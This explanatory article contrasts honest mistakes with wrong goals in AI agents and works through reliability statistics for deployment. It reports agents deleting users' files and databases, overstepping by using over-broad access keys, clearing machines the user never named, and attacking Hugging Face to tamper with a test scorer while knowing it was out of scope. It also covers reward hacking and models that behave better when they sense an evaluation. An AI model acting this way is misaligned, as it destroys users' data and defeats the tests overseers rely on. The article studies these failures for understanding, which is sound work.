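# Honest mistakes and wrong goals in AI systems, and whether deployment can be free of error

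## What makes a failure a mistake or a sign of a wrong goal

When an AI system does something its user did not want, it may have been trying to do the right thing and got it wrong, or it may have been pursuing something else. AI safety researchers distinguish the two because the remedies differ. Better information, more skill and more checking help against mistakes, but a system with the wrong goal needs a different goal, and extra skill can make it more dangerous. The distinction has become a practical concern with the spread of agents, which are AI systems, usually built on a language model, that carry out a task through a long series of their own actions, such as running commands and editing files.

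### One deletion, several explanations

On 10 July 2026, an agent doing a cleanup task for the AI investor Matt Shumer deleted most of the files in his home directory, the folder that holds nearly everything a user keeps on a computer. The agent ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released the day before. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a helper agent reportedly got a folder path wrong and ordered the deletion of the whole directory, and Shumer stopped it too late.

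Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex engineering team, described OpenAI's investigation of a handful of reports of deleted files in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Most of the deletions happened when users had given the agent full access to the machine without a sandbox, which isolates an agent's actions from the rest of the computer. To create a temporary folder, the model would try to redefine the setting that records where the home directory is, and would then accidentally delete the real home directory. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". Journalists at The Register were unsure that the phrase made sense. In a comment relayed in HotNews.ro's *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, they pointed out that people normally use it about other people, to suggest a lack of intent and to soften the punishment.

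Even if "honest" is the wrong word, Sottiaux was making a claim about causes, and there are competing explanations. An agent may delete the wrong files because it has a false belief about what they are. In a case from TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave his live files alone. The test environment that the agent had to rebuild contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but in this case pointed to the live files. The agent took them for ordinary folders and emptied them, deleting about 55,550 files in under two minutes, of which 48,218 were live.

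Or the agent may have understood the situation correctly and slipped in carrying out the plan. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a clear example. Anthropic's Claude was testing a script to make sure that it would never delete the user's home directory. The test correctly flagged the home directory as dangerous to delete, but the cleanup step reused the same variable name, so it took the home directory as its target and deleted it.

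A misread instruction can also cause a failure. A user who writes "clear out the old results" may mean last month's results, and an agent may reasonably take it to mean everything from before today.

The remaining explanation is that the agent put finishing the task above the user's wishes. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes a case at PocketOS, a software company, that can be read this way. An agent was working in a test copy of the company's systems when it hit a problem with its credentials. Nobody had told it to delete anything to solve the problem, but it improvised a fix using an access key with far wider powers than its intended purpose required. Within seconds it had deleted the live database and the backups stored beside it. The agent later stated that it had acted on unverified assumptions and had not understood the impact. If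 that account is accurate, the case looks more like one of false belief, though an agent's account after the event is weak evidence of what drove the action.

False beliefs, slips and misread instructions are *honest mistakes*, meaning failures by a system that was trying to do what its user or developer wanted but lacked the information or skill. A failure reflects a *wrong goal*, also called misalignment, if it happened because the system was pursuing something its user or developer did not want, or was giving too much weight to something they did want. Weight matters in the PocketOS case because an agent can have a good aim, finishing the job, and still go wrong by giving it too much weight relative to everything else the user cares about.

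### Intent alignment and outcome alignment

Both definitions depend on the word "trying", as does the best-known account of AI alignment. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. He later called this *intent alignment*, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP he defined a misaligned system as one that is not trying to do what we want.

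Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not know that the employer would mind it, and still be aligned. Suppose the assistant buys apples because they believe the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted and only guessed wrong about how to do so. On this view, teaching the assistant more about fruit preferences makes them a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

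Under *outcome alignment*, by contrast, an agent is aligned if its results are good. This is closer to what the owner of the deleted files cares about, but it doesn't distinguish bad motives from lack of skill, since a malicious agent and a clumsy one can both fail the test. An agent can also pass by luck. A cleanup agent that pursues nothing except free disk space will get excellent results as long as the disk contains only rubbish. Researchers disagree about whether good intentions are enough when a sincere mistake can be catastrophic, but even those who think they aren't need some way to assess intentions separately from results.

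The definition has weaknesses, some of which Christiano pointed out himself. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. We cannot simply infer a system's aim from its training objective, just as we cannot infer a person's aims from the fact that evolution selected humans for reproduction. For very weak systems, the question may be meaningless. There is also no sharp line between being wrong about what the user wants and wanting something else. An agent that diligently acts on a wildly mistaken picture of its user's wishes still counts as intent-aligned under the definition. It differs from an agent with a wrong goal in how it would respond to correction. The agent buying apples, for example, should switch to oranges once told that the user wants them.

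### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

Wrong goals have at least two well-studied origins, which need different fixes. Both are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a system's behaviour with a number called the reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored highly.

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the stated measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. When it happens during training, researchers call it reward hacking. The fault lies in the measure, which allows a high score for some behavior the developer would immediately reject.

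The largest known case of agents trying to do this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had cybersecurity tasks that were accidentally impossible, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR and from Redwood Research concluded that the agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, more than to steal the answers (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

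The investigators had some evidence of motive from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason the agents gave there for joining was to find out how to trick the scorer or tamper with it. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had set up no such check. This false belief shaped much of what they did, but the failure was not an honest mistake, because they would still have been trying to cheat if the belief had been true.

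*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the measure is flawless. The system learns to pursue something that coincided with the intended goal during training, and it skilfully keeps pursuing it in new situations where the two differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The simplest uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned a reward of 10 and nothing else earned any, as the designers intended, but in every training level the coin sat at the far right-hand end.

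The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin. Both goals had led to the same behavior in training, and going right was probably easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. They also give the contrast a mathematical form. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the full record of an agent's situations and actions. Then compare two probabilities:

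$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of seeing the record $\tau$ from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, averaged over all the rewards it might be pursuing, with weights $\eta$ for how plausible each was beforehand. $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is the same average for "devices", which are fixed patterns of behaviour that do not aim at anything. An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low but, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, meaning that its behaviour is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a device.

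The researchers computed these quantities only for a small grid world. For the video games, they proposed a plausible goal and checked it, acknowledging that other goals could fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, though further experiments favoured "go right". The formula also distinguishes competence from incompetence better than it distinguishes a wrong goal from a wrong belief. The agent that emptied 614 junctions mistook them for test folders and was highly competent at emptying them, so a record of its actions would also look as if it was aiming at that result.

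In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made the agent far better at pursuing the coin by putting it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the experiment and adds that an agent learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were scattered over only the rightmost 20% of the level. Both changes were to the training examples, not the reward. A better reward would not have helped, because the original was already correct.

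Sometimes the training examples don't show which goal is the right one. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. The agent had learned a wrong goal if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

### Random and systematic errors

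A *random error* varies when the same task is run again, while a *systematic error* recurs in the same form, whatever its cause. Both kinds can occur whether the system's goal is right or wrong, as the table shows, so consistency alone does not distinguish a mistake from a sign of a wrong goal.

| | Right goal | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Random error** | A reused variable name turns a test's cleanup step on the home directory. On another attempt the model would probably write the script differently. | An agent that gives too much weight to finishing oversteps the user's wishes in a few runs of a task and respects them in the others. |
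| **Systematic error** | An agent takes links to live files for ordinary test folders, and is likely to do so again until someone corrects it. | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level. |

Repetition alone is poor evidence of a wrong goal, as the junction case shows. Running the task again does not correct a false belief, so an agent that acts on one will tend to do the same damage each time while trying to help.

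The opposite inference also fails, because a wrong goal can produce irregular failures. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a retrained version of the coin agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, although it had apparently learned only to go right. The paper's baseline agent managed 55.50%, and the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The agent kept bumping into the coin on its way to somewhere else. An evaluator who saw only the score would have concluded that the agent's goal was the coin and that it was bad at getting it. The results varied between levels, not between runs of one level, but they could mislead an evaluator in the same way.

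Language-model agents can respond differently to the same request from one run to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, states that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though at low absolute rates. A low overall rate could come from a wrong priority that the model acts on occasionally or from a few unusual tasks that go wrong every time, and the rate alone cannot distinguish between them.

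### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Some failures are neither clearly mistakes nor clearly signs of a wrong goal. One such type is *biased reasoning*, which means reading the evidence selectively, in a way that favours continuing a course already chosen. An example from OpenAI's testing, reported in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026), may be of this type. A user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent could not find machines with those names, it picked three others without asking, shut down what was running on them and cleared them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

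The agent may have sincerely believed that these were the machines the user meant. But the missing names were a reason to stop, and it looked for substitutes instead. Ordinary false beliefs should make an agent too timid in some cases and too bold in others. If an agent's false beliefs nearly always permit the next step, they are not simply bad luck, even though each one is sincere.

*Recklessness* is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even though the action may cause harm. A reckless agent need not believe anything false, since it may recognise that the folder could contain something valuable and delete it anyway. OpenAI described something close to this in a diagnosis of GPT-5.6 published before the launch and reported by Сизов. It attributed misalignment in coding work to overeagerness to finish, combined with a habit of assuming that anything not clearly and explicitly prohibited was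 allowed. As one result, the model was careless with actions that could destroy things outside the task.

A reckless agent tries to do what its user asked but gives the user's other interests too little weight. Under the definition above, that makes its recklessness a case of wrong goals, though it can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI's system card treats destructive behaviour as both accident and misalignment. It includes a test for "accidental" destruction of data, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and equally good at finishing the task without them. It also counts unrequested actions in coding tasks as misaligned behaviour. According to HotNews.ro, the company's examples of misaligned conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to include deleting cloud data without asking for approval. A week after publishing the system card, OpenAI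 was calling the deletion of home directories an honest mistake. Both descriptions could be accurate if the deletion was an innocent slip but the model's readiness to run sweeping deletions without asking reflected wrong goals.

Observers also disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was a mistake or a sign of a wrong goal, and Claude's attacks on real systems during tests in 2026 raise a similar question. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents acted to solve their evaluation tasks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay summarised by The Indian Express, also stress that the agents were still trying to complete assigned work and that there is little evidence they had persistent goals of their own. In the same Indian Express article, the researcher Eryk Salvaggio warns that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" imply intentions that the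 behaviour may not establish. These are good reasons not to attribute a secret agenda to the agents, but the break-in was still not an honest mistake. METR found that the agents had recognised in their own reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and had joined it anyway.

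## How low an error rate must be, and how to show it

If an AI agent deletes someone's files, the loss is the same whether the agent made a mistake or gave too little weight to keeping them. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a system therefore needs to know how often it will fail as well as why. Nobody can show that a system never makes errors, because a finite number of successful runs cannot rule out a failure on the next one. A developer can only show that errors of a given kind are rarer than some stated rate, and for serious errors that rate may have to be very low.

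### Turning "error-free" into a target

An error rate means little without the unit it counts (a step, a task, an hour of operation), the number of those units the system will handle, and the severity of the failures. Take a company whose coding agent will do a million tasks a year. The company can live with thousands of failed attempts that a programmer notices and reruns. It cannot live with the agent wiping employees' files, and it decides that the chance of this happening even once in the year should be at most 5%. If each task carries an independent probability $p$ of such a deletion, the chance of at least one in $N$ tasks is

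$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

With a million tasks, the company needs $p$ to be about one deletion in 20 million tasks. A programmer who gives the same agent 1,000 tasks a year has the same 5% risk at a rate of one in 20,000. A rate that is low enough for one user can therefore be far too high across all users. OpenAI described GPT-5.6's tendency to go beyond its instructions as low in absolute terms, but users reported deleted files within days of the release.

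Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks an agent completes, so an agent that fails a task harmlessly scores the same as one that fails it and wipes a disk. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, borrows finer distinctions from safety-critical engineering: consistency (whether the system behaves the same way in repeated runs under identical conditions), robustness (whether it degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions change) and predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail). It also notes that every safety-critical field sets specific probabilities for catastrophic failures. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks and flags the other 5% is much easier to use than one with the same score whose failures look like successes.

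### How small errors add up

An agent has many chances to fail in a long task. Suppose the task has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $q$, errors are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail. The chance of success is then $q^n$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, and almost never completes a 1,000-step task. To complete a 1,000-step task 99% of the time, its error rate must be no higher than about one in 100,000 steps.

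*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that compounding also magnifies improvements. Under the same assumptions, the longest task an agent completes half the time has $\ln 0.5 / \ln q$ steps, which is 69 at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

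The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can repair its mistakes, as programmers do when they fix faulty code that won't run. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Noticing an error doesn't help if nobody can reverse the step, so deleting a folder that has no backup requires a far lower error rate than editing a function.

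An estimate that treats errors as independent is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested for this by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. The models had to look up numbers in a table and keep a running total over many turns. They made more new mistakes when the record of earlier turns contained more of their old ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Making the models larger did not eliminate the effect, but letting them reason before answering reduced it. Keeping a running total is very different from managing files or writing software, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a coding agent also works from a record of its own earlier actions, and its errors could well cluster for the same reason.

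### Time horizons and the half-life of an agent

Steps are hard to count in real work because people divide the same task into steps differently. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

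METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with relevant experience attempt most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success rate against human time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can keep working. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

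The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of the curve. As Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observed, METR's early data fitted fairly well with a constant hazard, meaning that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. The success rate then decays with task length in the way that a radioactive sample decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

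$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

$S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a human time $t$, and $T_p$ is the horizon at success rate $p$. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

An agent's horizon is much shorter when higher reliability is required. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a horizon of 3.9 hours at 80%, 10 minutes at 99% and 1 minute at 99.9%, and each further nine divides the horizon by ten. When horizons were doubling every seven months in METR's data, Ord calculated that each extra nine would come about two years after the one before. At the more recent pace of a doubling every four months, the gap would be about 13 months.

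Measured reliability is even lower than the constant-hazard formula predicts. METR puts the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it added in May 2026, at at least 16 hours for 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes for 80%, where the formula predicts at least 5 hours. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had already found that earlier models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter.

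### Why agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life predicts

Agents may be most likely to fail near the start of a task. Ord gave up his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another analyst fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^k}$, to METR's data. Here $s$ sets the time scale, and the hazard is constant if $k=1$, falls as the task goes on if $k<1$ and rises if $k>1$. The estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

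The other explanation is that some tasks are harder for an agent than others of the same length. An agent could have a half-life of 4.5 hours on half of the tasks and 125 hours on the other half. Its hazard would be constant on every task, yet its overall success rate would be 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours 8 minutes, almost exactly METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The hard tasks would account for most of the failures at short lengths, and the easy ones for most of the successes at long lengths.

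There is direct evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR reports that an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A figure that OpenAI published for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5% of the questions in a data analysis test correctly on all five attempts. It might have a 91% chance of answering any given question correctly on each attempt, since $0.91^5 \approx 0.625$, or it might always get 62.5% of the questions right and regularly fail on the others.

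Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot settle which explanation is right. METR fits a log-logistic curve, $S(t)=1/(1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta})$. If $\beta$ is at most 1, or equivalently if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve, and so can a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. Claude Mythos Preview meets this condition, since its 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

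Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant, succeeding twice at a two-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a four-hour task, so the curve for two successes in a row should match the ordinary curve at double the length. If the hazard falls during tasks, the curves should differ by at least that factor of two in length. If agents always solve some tasks and never solve others, the curves should be the same. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, the data pointed to a rising hazard, as self-conditioning would suggest.

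That last result is fragile. It disappeared in METR's newer dataset when Zhao used only the tasks on which humans had been timed, and it relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that runs of the same task are independent. Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint that credits AI tools with much of the mathematics. But the negative finding, that the curve alone does not show agents becoming safer as they go, follows from a short proof, and the mixture above is an example.

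A company choosing which work to give an agent would act differently on the two explanations. If failures cluster at the start of a run, it should monitor the start of every run. If they cluster in certain tasks, it should identify those tasks and assign them to people. Rerunning such a task and taking a majority vote would not help much, because the agent would make the same mistake in most of the runs.

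### How far the horizons can be trusted

A deployment that needs 99% reliability depends on a part of the curve where METR has little data. The table shows the results if the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is exactly 16 hours. The log-logistic and Weibull curves also pass through its measured 80% horizon, but the constant-hazard curve does not.

| Assumed curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
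|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 83 seconds |
| Log-logistic | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Weibull | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |

Fitting all the results instead of two points can widen the disagreement. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic figure, although both curves fit the data about equally well. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

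The time a task takes a human may also be the wrong scale for such short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks without assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI systems barely changed between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If a 20-minute task is barely harder for an agent than a 3-minute one, a "99% horizon of 4 minutes" is a poor guide to what the agent can safely do.

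The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Such an error would move the 50% and 80% horizons together, so it cannot explain the gap between them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of what a particular agent can do.

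METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind the Mythos figure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues refer to this problem in the title of METR's update of 20 November 2026, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the range over which the 50% horizon can be measured, but they don't help measure the 99% horizon, which depends on short tasks.

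### What a clean test record proves

A company can avoid extrapolating by testing the agent on its own kind of work. Suppose it runs $n$ independent tasks, chosen at random from the mix the agent will meet in use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

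$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean trials, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million clean trials, or 4.7 million trials if one fails. The company that wanted at most one wiped disk in 20 million tasks would need about 58 million clean tasks, as many as it runs in 58 years.

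The trials also have to use different tasks. If an agent always mistakes a certain kind of link for an ordinary folder, running it a thousand times on tasks without such links will not expose the error. METR's six runs per task help measure consistency, but they add much less than six new tasks would. Even an agent that passed all 228 tasks in a suite would have shown only that it fails on fewer than about 1.3% of similar tasks.

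Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a test with no failures would have to last 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system meets this target. Butler and Finelli showed that models of how software improves as engineers fix its bugs do not solve the problem. Running several separately written versions does not solve it either, because the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and testing cannot establish independence at such low failure rates.

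Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what an observer should expect after watching a system run for a time $t_0$ without failure. If the observer began with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, the chance that the system survives a further time $t$ is

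$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

On this view, the chance of another clean period as long as the first is therefore only one half. After 3 million clean trials, for example, the next 3 million are as likely as not to include a failure. To be more confident, an observer needs good evidence from elsewhere, such as a mathematical proof that part of the software is correct, and must justify that evidence too.

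In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to show how safe they are. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the cars' own death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Companies could collect that much evidence only by putting the cars into service, and their accident records since then are part of the case for or against deployment.

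AI agents are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. At that scale, 1,000 copies could complete 3 million one-hour tasks in about four months. But the result applies only to the version tested, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. The developer also has to check 3 million outcomes, which in practice means using software to do it.

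### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible outputs, so a tester can sometimes also find out how likely the model was to fail. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict behaviour over far more queries than they tested. For each test query, they estimated the *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. This might be one in a million for a typical query and one in a thousand for the worst.

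The worst queries matter most at scale, and a larger set of queries will usually contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. After a suitable transformation, the largest values lie close to a straight line, which they extended to predict the worst case among up to 1,000 times as many queries. During deployment, a developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and use it to estimate how much longer the risk will stay low.

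The forecast depends on the line continuing and on future queries resembling the test queries. The second condition fails when an attacker searches for a query that makes the model misbehave. Testers can run such searches themselves, but Jones and colleagues point out that they may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and may miss real ones by searching in the wrong place. Forecasting is best suited to single answers. An agent that takes hundreds of actions may have countless ways to cause the same damage, and their combined probability is much harder to estimate.

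### When test results do not carry over

All these calculations assume that the test resembles deployment, that the scoring is right, and that the system behaves the same way in both settings. Any of these assumptions may be false, and running more trials does not make up for that.

Real work is usually messier than a test. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its follow-up work found that agents did substantially worse when their output was judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its own index of benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts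 with data from inside OpenAI. He argues that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and a company's ordinary work is not a controlled test. Still, his comparison and Epoch's trial both suggest that people should expect less from an agent than its benchmark scores imply.

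An agent's permissions can affect its error rate as much as its task does. A million error-free runs inside a sandbox would provide little evidence of how often an agent with full access to a machine destroys a home directory.

A test can also mark right answers wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. An apparent failure rate of a few percent on such a benchmark may mostly reflect faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores.

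Errors that let bad work pass are more dangerous for someone trying to prove reliability. An automatic checker that misses one harmful action in a hundred will hardly change a measured success rate of 80%. But if it misses a whole class of harmful actions, 3 million runs can show no failures even though the agent repeatedly does the same damage. METR has people review runs that its software flags as possible reward hacking, which is feasible for about a thousand runs but not for millions.

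Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 83% figure is probably out of date.

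There is evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning models covertly broke rules less often when they believed that someone was evaluating their alignment, and more often when they believed that nobody was. Recognising a test can also lead to bad behaviour. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents knew they were being tested, and that knowledge gave them a scorer to attack.

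If a model is careful whenever it recognises a test, only the trials it mistakes for real use count as evidence about deployment. If it recognises 90% of trials as tests, three million clean trials count as only 300,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The tester also has to guess that percentage, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Replaying tasks from real users makes a test harder to recognise and closer to actual work, but an agent may still notice that the files are copies or that nobody answers its messages.

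## Which errors cannot be eliminated

Testing can show that errors are rare but not that they never happen. Several researchers have tried to prove that some errors will happen however good the system is. Each proof depends on an assumption about what the system knows or has to do. A developer who can make that assumption false may be able to avoid the error.

### When the request leaves the answer open

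In the earlier example, a user tells an agent to "clear out the old results". Given everything the agent can see, there is a 70% chance that the user means all results from before today and a 30% chance that they mean only last month's. An agent that has to choose will be wrong at least 30% of the time on requests like this. A more capable agent might notice clues that a weaker one misses, but once it has used them all, only the user knows which results they meant.

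In general, let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that $y$ is the right response to a request $x$, given everything the system can find out. The lowest possible error rate is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\bigl(1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Statisticians call this minimum error rate the Bayes error. If one request in 100 is as ambiguous as the example and the rest are perfectly clear, the Bayes error is 0.3%. Few wrong guesses will wipe a disk, but 0.3% is 60,000 times the one-in-20-million rate that the company with a million tasks a year needed for its worst failures.

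The choice with the lowest error rate is not always the best one. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user wants all the results deleted and a 30% chance that they want only last month's deleted. Suppose also that deleting results the user wanted to keep is 100 times as harmful as leaving behind results they wanted gone. Deleting everything has an expected harm of $0.3 \times 100 = 30$, and deleting only last month's results has an expected harm of $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. The agent should delete only last month's results, even though it will misjudge what the user meant 70% of the time. Scoring the agent on its error rate would push it towards deleting everything.

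This minimum applies only if the agent has to act on what it already knows. If it can ask the user and the reply settles the matter, asking is worthwhile whenever the loss from asking is less than 0.7. Some uncertainty would remain even if the agent could ask, since the user may not know whether they will need a file next year.

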